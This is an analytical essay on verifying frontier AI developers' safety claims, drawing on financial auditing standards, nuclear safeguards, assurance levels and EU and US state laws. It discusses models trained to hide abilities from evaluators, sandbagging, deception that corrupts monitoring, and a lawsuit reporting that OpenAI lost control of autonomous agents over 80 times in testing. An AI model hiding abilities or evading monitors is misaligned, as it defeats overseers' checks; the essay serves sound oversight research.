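The main international rules come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) applies to checks on subjects other than past financial information, so it could cover an AI evaluation. Practitioners who aren't accountants may use it if they follow ethical and quality-control rules at least as demanding as those for accountants. The standard is still in use, and the IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on outside experts for work beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

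Under this standard, auditors can offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states the conclusion positively. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and states only that it has found nothing to suggest the claim is materially wrong. In the invented case, a reasonable-assurance report would state that the model falls below the threshold of 10 tasks, while a limited-assurance report would state only that the verifier had found no reason to believe otherwise.

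The two sentences sound alike but require different amounts of work. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must learn how the company controls the preparation of its figures and do more than ask staff whether they apply those controls. For limited assurance, the auditor need only consider how the company prepared the figures. But if it notices a sign of material error, it must investigate until it can confirm the error or judge it unlikely. The auditor must also state in a limited-assurance report that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance would have been.

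Where appropriate, the report must describe significant limits of the measurement itself. A verifier of AI evaluations could use this part to list questions that nobody can answer yet, such as whether a model's success on practice networks predicts its success against a real company.

### Why a signed statement is not enough

Auditors call a written assurance a written representation. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018), the Irish audit regulator's edition of the international standard, requires auditors to ask managers to confirm in writing that they have recorded all transactions and provided all the relevant information they agreed to provide. Auditors may also ask for other statements, such as about the managers' intentions, which can be hard to establish any other way.

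A company's representation counts as evidence but is never sufficient on its own, and an auditor that receives a reliable one must still do all the other work. Even after reading every file it could find, the auditor can't conclude that managers provided everything unless they have confirmed it when asked.

IAASA gives two reasons for asking in writing. Managers may think harder about a statement they have to sign, and if they change the wording or refuse, the auditor learns that there may be a problem. METR's questions about the chain of thought had a similar effect at Anthropic, where staff rechecked their first answer and found it was probably wrong.

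The date of the representation must be as close as practicable to the date of the auditor's report, and no later. Even one day can matter for AI models, as it did when OpenAI reported a possible bug in the checkpoint it had just given METR.

If a managers' representation conflicts with other evidence, the auditor must try to resolve the conflict. If it can't, it has to reconsider the managers' competence and integrity, and how far it can trust their other statements. An AI verifier that followed this rule would re-examine the developer's other assurances after finding a false answer it couldn't explain.

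### What auditors write when evidence is missing

IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* covers cases where an auditor finds a material error or can't get enough evidence to rule one out. The auditor's response depends on whether the problem is pervasive, which usually means it affects, or could affect, a large part of the accounts. The table applies the same scheme to AI audits, with invented examples.

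| | Problem limited to one part | Pervasive problem |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a material error | Qualified opinion: the filters fail in one language | Adverse opinion: customers get a different and more capable model |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: the developer has no filter logs for one product | Disclaimer of opinion: the verifier can't tell whether training suppressed the ability that the tests measure |

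In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts with a stated exception. When the exception concerns missing evidence, the auditor must use the words "except for the possible effects of" the matter and explain why it could not get the evidence. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion. It can say that the company engaged it to audit the accounts, but not that it has audited them. It also may not add a clean opinion on one part of the same accounts.

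If managers restrict the audit in a way likely to affect the opinion, the auditor must ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor normally tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails, the auditor qualifies the opinion or, when the gap in evidence is pervasive, withdraws from the audit or disclaims an opinion. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) still requires auditors to modify the opinion when evidence is missing.

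If managers won't confirm that they have recorded everything and shared all the relevant information, the auditor must disclaim an opinion. According to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, this is because the possible effects aren't confined to particular items and are therefore pervasive. Under this rule, a developer that declined to confirm that it had disclosed every test run would get no opinion, however good the verifier's own tests were. Apollo's right to explain how a refusal limits its conclusions is a much milder remedy.

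METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report shows that searching for other evidence can work in AI, but METR could rely partly on months of public use, which a verifier of an unreleased model would not have.

The standard also covers what the IAASB calls "extremely rare circumstances", in which an auditor has enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but still can't form an opinion because the uncertainties might interact. This may be fairly common in AI audits. For example, if a developer trained its model to hide an ability, the verifier's own attempts to elicit it may fail, so evidence that the model lacks the ability depends on the premise that the developer didn't train the model to hide it.

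Disclaimers also put less pressure on AI developers. Many companies must get an audit opinion because the law or their lenders require one, but a developer that volunteered for an audit can end it if the auditor threatens a disclaimer.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

Financial auditors can often check whether a company's accounts are complete by comparing them with records the company doesn't write, such as bank statements and suppliers' invoices. Nuclear inspectors had fewer such records and eventually needed new legal powers to look for what states had left out of their declarations.

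The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors measure the material, compare the results with the state's accounts, and use seals and cameras to detect any removal. These checks establish whether the declaration is correct, meaning that the declared material is where it should be, but not whether it is complete, meaning that the state has no undeclared material.

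Until the early 1990s, routine IAEA inspections concentrated on the correctness of what states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly at Tuwaitha, a complex where the IAEA had regularly inspected declared material. Checking that material more carefully would not have exposed the enrichment work.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had done so several times. The samples gave the agency evidence that was independent of the declaration. The agency then asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding undeclared waste, and North Korea refused.

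In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report on additional activities, such as uranium mining, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places in those states, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples that may contain traces of undeclared work.

The agency's annual conclusions reflect this difference in powers. For a state with both agreements, the IAEA can conclude, after sufficient evaluation, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For a state with only the safeguards agreement, it concludes only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. An AI verifier could likewise write "the runs disclosed to us" rather than "all runs" unless it has independent evidence about all of them.

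AI verifiers could easily borrow the wording of nuclear inspectors' reports, but it would be harder to give them the inspectors' powers. Inspectors also have an advantage over AI verifiers because nuclear work tends to leave physical traces. Uranium particles can stay on a wall for years, while a deleted test run on a few dozen chips may leave nothing an outsider can find.

### Four assurance levels for AI audits

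*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, draws on accounting and arms control to define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and carelessness, while those at AAL-3 and AAL-4 also aim to catch deliberate deception. The table gives the paper's estimates from January 2026.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
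| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of a model, chains of thought, control of some filters, written representations | Gray-box access, samples of logs and training data, records of chip use, interviews across departments | White-box access to all models, all relevant staff, any system or decision | Also tamper-evident logs throughout, and site visits at short notice |
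| Methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities, limited attacks, document review | Repeats of some company tests, searches for sandbagging, checks that the tested model is the one in use | Continuous monitoring of models and chips, review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware attestation, destructive tests of sample chips, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, undisclosed models, gaps between documents and practice, concealment | Problems in areas not sampled, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Highly sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring, collusion, compromised chips | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
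| Auditor still assumes | The company's statements are largely true | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Nobody has found such a method or flaw |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness | Achievable at once | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

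Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "limited assurance", but acknowledge that some professions wouldn't count such work as an audit. They took the idea of very high assurance from arms control, because auditing doesn't define it. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and the estimates may be too low. The computing credits for METR's Hugging Face investigation were worth about $400,000, which alone falls within the estimated cost range for an entire AAL-1 audit.

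The levels apply to a company as a whole because a clean result for one model can mislead. An auditor might find that the main public product is well controlled and miss an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. But broader evaluations are harder. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results have many more sources of variation when evaluators move from a single model to a system, and then to several interacting agents. Auditors who assess the whole company may therefore be addressing the right question with weaker measurements.

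The estimate for AAL-1 was sound. In January, Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) described this level as similar to the outside evaluations AI companies already used. But some evaluations fall short of it. SecureBio had four business days with Astra before its release, far less than the few weeks that Brundage and colleagues have in mind.

AAL-2 seems to be arriving late. METR's study of Anthropic was about the right length, but it measured research speed and did not audit safety claims. Apollo's planned four-month assessment of OpenAI is a closer match, but Apollo can hardly finish it before mid-March 2027.

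METR's broad access at Anthropic has some features of AAL-3. But AAL-3 also requires several auditors, who may examine any system or decision, and Anthropic excludes some categories of information from METR's access. A full AAL-3 audit in early 2027 looks unlikely.

Engineers have built parts of the technology for AAL-4, such as FlashProve, but not a complete working system. In January, Brundage and colleagues had called AAL-4 infeasible and said the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments starting soon.

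Someone also has to turn the levels into working rules. The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) partly to do this. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes plans for pilot audits that would take the field "from 0 to 1". The White House Accord commits its signatories to working with an outside auditor or evaluator, but NPR reports that evaluators have no uniform rules. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California's governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit.

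Even a well-defined level would leave out much of what a reader needs. A verifier may have excellent evidence about which model the company serves and none about how the company trained it. Averaging the two would describe neither accurately, so the report should also address each premise separately.

### A statement of reliance for the invented claim

A statement of reliance is the part of an audit report that lists each premise the verifier accepted from the developer without independent evidence. Most premises rest partly on evidence and partly on the developer's word, so a useful statement has to separate the two.

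Suppose a verifier spends six weeks on the claim that the invented model solves only 4 of the 50 hacking tasks and is safe to release. It reads the log of the published run, repeats the test three times with the developer's settings, and gets scores of 4, 5 and 6. When the verifier uses its own harness and allows ten attempts per task, the model solves 8. The verifier hashes the weights it tested and finds that production servers selected by the developer hold the same files. It spends five days attacking the filters. It sees no records of training or chip use, but the developer's head of training signs an assurance that no training reduced the model's hacking ability.

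| Premise | Evidence seen | Who produced it | What the verifier assumed | What would falsify it | When it expires | Does the conclusion survive if it is false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full elicitation | Score of 8 with ten attempts; setup guide | Verifier; developer | The guide describes the best method the developer knows | A practical method that solves 10 tasks | After three months, or when a better harness appears | No; the margin is only 2 tasks |
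| No change since the test | Promise to report changes | Developer | The developer will keep its promise | An unreported change to the product | At the first change to the weights, tools or filters | Only if the change adds no dangerous ability |
| Honest training history | Signed assurance | Head of training | No training suppressed hacking ability or used the 50 tasks | Training records, or a score of 10 after extra training | At the next training run | No; every score could be too low |
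| All runs reported | Log of one run; three re-runs | Developer; verifier | No hidden run used better settings | Authentic log of a hidden run that solved 10 tasks | When the developer runs the test again | Yes, if hidden runs used the same settings |
| Same model | Matching hashes | Verifier, on servers the developer chose | The other servers hold the same files | A server with different weights | When the weights or their number format change | Only if the other model is no more capable |
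| Working safeguards | Five days of attacks; filter logs | Verifier; developer | Customers get the filters that the verifier attacked | A repeatable way past the filters | At the next change to the filters | The score does; the decision to release may not |

The rows are ordered by how likely each premise is to overturn the conclusion, in the verifier's estimate, with the most likely first. That likelihood is the chance that the premise is false multiplied by the chance that the conclusion would then fail. Suppose the verifier sees a 20 per cent chance that the developer knows a better method of elicitation, and a 50 per cent chance that such a method would push the score to 10. That premise adds about 10 percentage points of doubt. If the training assurance has a 3 per cent chance of being false, and a false one would have a 90 per cent chance of overturning the conclusion, it adds less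 than 3. The elicitation premise therefore goes above the training premise, even though the training premise has the weakest evidence.

The verifier must also decide what opinion this evidence supports. The training premise rests only on the developer's representation, which is never sufficient evidence by itself under financial auditing rules. Because a false representation would undermine every score, the gap is pervasive under those rules, and the verifier should disclaim an opinion on whether the model is below the threshold.

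An outside evaluator could publish its scores as findings without drawing a conclusion from them. Accountants do similar work, called agreed-upon procedures, in which they carry out specified checks and report only the results. The IAASB doesn't count this as assurance. Many AI evaluations may be closer to this than to an audit, and a similar label would make readers less likely to overrate them.

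The statement also shows which additional access would help most. If the developer let the verifier train the model on correct solutions to similar tasks, and the score stayed below 10, the verifier would have some independent evidence about suppressed ability. The evidence would not be conclusive, because such training doesn't always bring out a hidden skill, but it might be enough for the verifier to replace the disclaimer with a qualified opinion. That opinion could state that, except for the possible effects of undisclosed training, the verifier had found nothing to suggest that the tested model solves 10 or more of the tasks.

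### Boilerplate, weak spots and inattentive readers

A statement of reliance could easily turn into boilerplate. The standard on written representations includes a sample letter, and a company's lawyers could soon produce an equivalent for AI. Fear of lawsuits may also lead auditors to list every premise they can think of, which would protect them but make the important ones hard to find.

*Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, reports one commenter's view that AI audits should stay close to yes-or-no questions if auditors can be liable for false assurance. The columns for what would falsify a premise and when it expires make this easier by turning a vague caution into something a person can check. The NTIA itself considers it critical that auditors disclose their scope and methods, particularly while audits differ so much.

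Ranking the premises also helps reduce boilerplate. An auditor could keep in the main text only those that add more than a set amount of doubt, such as 1 percentage point, and move the rest to an appendix. The percentages would be rough, and another verifier might choose different ones. But a disagreement over whether elicitation deserves 5 points or 15 would be informative. Auditors should also mark what has changed since the last report. If the rows for two very different models are identical, the auditor probably copied them.

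A more serious objection is that the list would reveal where the checks are weak. This would help a dishonest developer less than it would help outsiders, such as a criminal who wants to get around the filters or another developer that expects the same verifier next month. In the invented case, the developer already knows that nobody looked at its training records, because it decided what to show the verifier.

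The verifier can keep such details in a confidential version for the regulator. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that the company's board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report, while the company publishes a summary that the auditor has confirmed as fair. The public version should still contain a row for every important premise, even if it omits the number of days the verifier spent on the filters or the kinds of attack it tried. If it leaves out whole rows, readers will assume that the verifier checked more than it did.

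Secrecy offers little protection against the developer itself, but unpredictable checks can help. Suppose the verifier chooses two of the six premises at random each year for a much deeper check, and the developer learns the choice only when the check begins. A developer that lies about one premise then has a one-in-three chance of facing a deep check on it in any year, and about a 70 per cent chance over three years (1 − (2/3)³). This works only if the developer has agreed in advance to give the verifier access to whatever records the chosen checks require.

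Readers may also ignore the list and look only at the overall verdict. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares AI auditors with the credit-rating agencies before the crash of 2008. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency wouldn't give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant one. An assurance level could become a similar label that buyers quote without reading the premises behind it.

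Auditors can make the premises harder to miss by putting the most important one in the conclusion, as a qualified opinion does with its "except for" wording. Expiry dates also help if passing them has a consequence. Brundage and colleagues suggest certificates that an auditor flags or downgrades after a material change. Without reading the report, a customer whose contract requires a valid certificate would then notice that a filter had changed.

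Better wording won't stop a developer from looking for an auditor who leaves unflattering rows out of the report. The penalties for poor audits can be small. Scholl notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000. If every auditor had to use the same form, a developer would gain less by switching auditors, although an accommodating auditor could still fill it in to the developer's advantage.

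The statement should name the person who vouched for each premise that rests on the developer's word. Financial auditors ask for representations from managers who are responsible for the matter and know about it, and the Irish standard recommends that the board provide the most critical ones. A named person has more reason to check, particularly where a false statement carries legal penalties. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. Because that evidence concerns auditors, it only suggests that signatures would make developers more careful.

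A signed statement is limited by what the signatory knows. IAASA allows managers to sign "to the best of their knowledge and belief" if they are suitably placed to know, and an auditor may ask them to confirm that they made appropriate inquiries first. These inquiries matter more in AI, where several teams may have shaped one model's training. The head of training in the invented case should therefore list the teams consulted and the records searched. The verifier can then question any team missing from the list, such as the one that wrote the scoring programs.

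## What the law attaches to a developer's word

A verifier who can't check a developer's signed assurance in advance can rely on it somewhat more if the truth is likely to come out later and the developer would then lose more than it gained by lying. The European Union and three American states now have penalties for some false statements by AI developers.

### When a lie costs more than it gains

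The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover for supplying false information. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. If the company estimates a 5 per cent chance that the authorities will discover a lie, the expected fine is at most €75 million (0.05 × €1.5 billion).

Suppose an honest answer would delay a release and cost the company €200 million in profit. A company that cared only about money would lie, because it would gain €200 million and expect to lose €75 million in fines. With the same fine, honesty would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery exceeded about 13 per cent (200 / 1,500). If the chance stayed at 5 per cent, the fine would have to exceed €4 billion, or 8 per cent of turnover.

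The calculation assumes the maximum fine, which a first offence might not lead to. It also leaves out lost customers, private lawsuits and most people's reluctance to lie. It is more useful for comparing ways to strengthen a law than for predicting what a company will do. The table shows how the expected fine changes with the chance of discovery for the €1.5 billion fine and for a $1 million fine, the most Illinois can impose for a first violation.

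| How the lie could come out | Chance | Expected cost, €1.5 billion fine | Expected cost, $1 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator has one 5 per cent chance of finding it | 5% | €75 million | $50,000 |
| A regulator has a 5 per cent chance each year for five years | 23% | €339 million | $226,000 |
| Three employees know, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it | 27% | €407 million | $271,000 |
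| Fifty employees know, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it | 64% | €954 million | $636,000 |

Whistleblowers can therefore raise the expected penalty for lying as much as a much larger fine would. If only three employees know about unreported test runs and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting them, the chance of discovery is under 6 per cent. Legal protection that raised each person's chance of reporting to 10 per cent would raise the chance of discovery to about 27 per cent. These figures treat the employees' decisions as independent, which is optimistic, because one dismissal can frighten a whole team.

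Old records matter for a similar reason. A regulator can find a lie in its fifth year only if the evidence still exists, so only the first row of the table applies to a company that may delete its test logs after a few months. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

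Fines do much less to prevent honest mistakes. The Anthropic staff who told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought apparently believed it, and people don't expect to be fined for a statement they think is true. A penalty for carelessness can still give the company a reason to check first. Suppose an inquiry costing €100,000 would cut the chance of a false answer from 10 to 2 per cent, and a false answer had a 5 per cent chance of being discovered. At the EU maximum, the inquiry would save €6 million in expected fines (0.08 × 0.05 × €1.5 billion). With a $1 million maximum it would save $4,000, so the company would lose money by checking. Even a large fine comes after the verifier has relied on the mistake, and somebody still has to look at the records to correct it.

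### The European rules

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act requires and for any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and the fines for a false answer. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

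Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office run its own evaluation of a model if the developer's answers are insufficient, or to investigate large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code. It can therefore replace some of the developer's statements with its own evidence. None of the American state laws lets a regulator do this directly.

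Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, or if the provider refuses access for an evaluation. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

This rule is unusually useful for completeness claims because it covers "incomplete" answers. If the Commission asked for every run of the 50 hacking tasks and the invented developer sent only the run that scored 4, the answer would be accurate but still punishable. But the Commission has to ask for every run. If it asked only for the logs behind the published score, the developer could answer fully without mentioning the other five runs.

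The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models, with two main exceptions. They may skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

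Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each such model. The report must justify the claim that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions resemble the column in a statement of reliance for what would falsify each premise. But the code doesn't require developers to mark which premises an outsider has verified and which rest on their own word.

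### Three state laws built on one template

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their main duties fall on frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. The deadline for incident reports is 72 hours in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

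| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Fines since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| What developers must state | Technical documentation, and further information on request | Framework, risk summaries, serious incidents | Much the same as in California | The same, plus an annual audit report |
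| To whom | The Commission | The public and the state | The public and the state | The public and the state |
| Who may check | The Commission and experts it appoints | No compulsory auditor | No compulsory auditor | An independent auditor the developer hires |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
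| Incomplete answers | Punishable as such | Punishable if misleading | Punishable if misleading | Punishable if misleading |
| Must anyone list the unverified premises? | No | No | No | No, but the auditor must describe the information it reviewed |

California's Attorney General enforces SB 53's civil penalties. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, with the prominent exception of the Illinois audit. The Illinois law also has the most detailed provisions on what an outside checker may see.

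The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own framework.

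This wording does not limit the ban to public statements, so it seems to cover a false answer to an auditor if the answer concerns catastrophic risk. The Act exempts statements made in good faith that were also reasonable under the circumstances. A head of training who signed an assurance without asking the teams involved might be sincere but still fail the reasonableness condition. The exception could therefore encourage developers to make the inquiries that prevent honest mistakes, although the penalty is too small to justify the expense of many such inquiries.

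The ban is weaker on omissions. Publishing the score of 4 without the higher scores would probably be misleading, but if a developer said nothing about its model's training history, a prosecutor would have to explain which statement the silence made misleading. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly was clearer about one type of certificate. Under that bill, it would have been a violation to misstate a fact or "to omit a material fact".

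From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such duty in the United States. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes.

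The auditor's report must cover the developer's compliance, any material deviations, its internal controls, the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. Readers will learn what the auditor looked at but will have to work out which premises the auditor accepted without evidence. The Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", which could in time include accountants' rules on missing evidence.

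An Illinois audit tests whether the developer complied with the law and doesn't directly test whether a model is safe. If the invented developer had set its threshold at 40 hacking tasks instead of 10, it could comply with its own framework and still release a dangerous model. However, the section of the Act that the auditor must check also contains the ban on false statements. An auditor who reads that requirement literally would have to check whether the developer's statements about catastrophic risk were true, which is much harder than checking whether it published the right documents.

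Illinois officials will normally see less than the auditor. The developer sends the state's Attorney General and emergency agency a redacted copy of the audit report, and their right to request the report is also subject to redactions. An Attorney General who suspects a false statement may therefore have to use other legal powers to get the redacted passage that would prove it. In 2024 the California Legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have given that state's Attorney General the unredacted audit report on request, but the governor vetoed it.

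### Voluntary audits, a federal bill and the Accord

California is regulating AI auditors before it requires audits. The governor signed two laws on this on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but does not decide the case.

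An earlier version of SB 813 would have given audits much more legal weight. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a certified developer would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless an injured person rebutted that presumption. Removing the presumption was sensible while audits depend so heavily on developers' statements, because a false assurance that the auditor failed to detect could have helped protect the developer that gave it.

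The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. According to the official summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must give the company a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law's rules. The summary mentions no duty to list what the auditor took on trust.

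Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan are among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026. The bill would create national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and a developer's duties would depend on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An independent organisation would have to judge whether a company's safety protocols reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

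This would go further than the Illinois audit, because the organisation would have to reach a conclusion about risk as well as compliance. It would also need more evidence, so it would rely more on the developer. The sponsors want uniform national rules to replace differing state laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois must designate any federal requirements it considers at least equivalent to its own, and that developers can then comply with those instead. How a federal law treats omissions could therefore matter in Illinois too.

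The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, sets no legal penalty for a false or incomplete answer and gives no regulator a right to inspect what a signatory tells its outside auditor. A company that publicly claimed to follow the Accord while ignoring it could still be sued under general consumer law, which covers misleading claims about voluntary promises.

### California's suit against OpenAI

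California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's general consumer law on 16 November 2026, following the attack on Hugging Face in July. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The office also alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

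The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It alleges, among other things, that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its model development and testing. The second is that unsafe development and testing amounted to a public nuisance, which concerns OpenAI's conduct more than its words.

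False statements are therefore part of the first claim, while omissions have a smaller role. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's argument that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the statements at issue are those OpenAI made to consumers and the public. None of these accounts mentions a false answer to an outside evaluator or a claim for the penalties in SB 53.

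General consumer law has one advantage over SB 53 in a case like this. Under the Unfair Competition Law, California courts ask whether a statement was likely to deceive the public, so the state doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. But SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with court orders and any profits that OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty violations would cost a defendant $200,000, but if the court counted each misled customer separately, a million of them would cost it $2.5 billion. Taking away the profits removes the gain only from lies that are discovered. If most lies stay hidden, lying is still profitable on average, and only an additional penalty can make it unprofitable.

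Much of the evidence seems to have come from OpenAI. IBTimes UK reports that the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. It also reports that the state had served the company with an investigative subpoena in October. The subpoena gave the state leverage that METR and other voluntary evaluators lack. But companies that see their disclosures quoted in a complaint may become more guarded with those evaluators.

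OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has worked extensively and transparently to address the problem. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Employees and auditors

The Illinois law bars employers from punishing employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation of the Act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk can violate the Act, so such an employee with reasonable cause to think an assurance breaks the law can report it and be protected. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors each quarter, though not with a director accused in the report.

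The Illinois Act protects disclosures to the state, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, but it doesn't mention outside auditors. An employee who told the auditor about a false assurance, rather than the Attorney General, might therefore have to rely on other laws or on a contract for protection. An embedded evaluator most needs to hear from that employee. The OpenAI researchers who lost their jobs in October alleged that working with outsiders was part of the reason.

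The definition of a covered employee may also be too narrow. An engineer who writes a scoring program may know that it reads the chain of thought but not be responsible for assessing the risk of serious incidents. The state's general whistleblower law still applies to such employees. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers reports of AI Act violations, so protection does not depend on having a particular job description.

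The new laws do fairly little to change auditors' incentives to be careful. The Illinois penalties apply only to large developers, so an auditor who signs a false report faces no fine under that Act, though other laws may apply. California can remove an auditor from the AB 1405 registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Under SB 813, the agency that designates verification organisations must consider material misrepresentations in their audit reports when it sets procedures for suspending them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach.

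Losing its licence would hurt a firm that depends on audits, but it wouldn't compensate anyone who relied on a bad report. Courts have been reluctant to make auditors compensate everyone who relies on their reports. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on accounts that an accounting firm had carelessly certified. New York's highest court held that the firm didn't owe the lender damages for negligence, partly because anyone might read a certificate, so the firm's liability would have no clear limit. The court left open a claim for fraud, which could include accountants claiming to know something they didn't.

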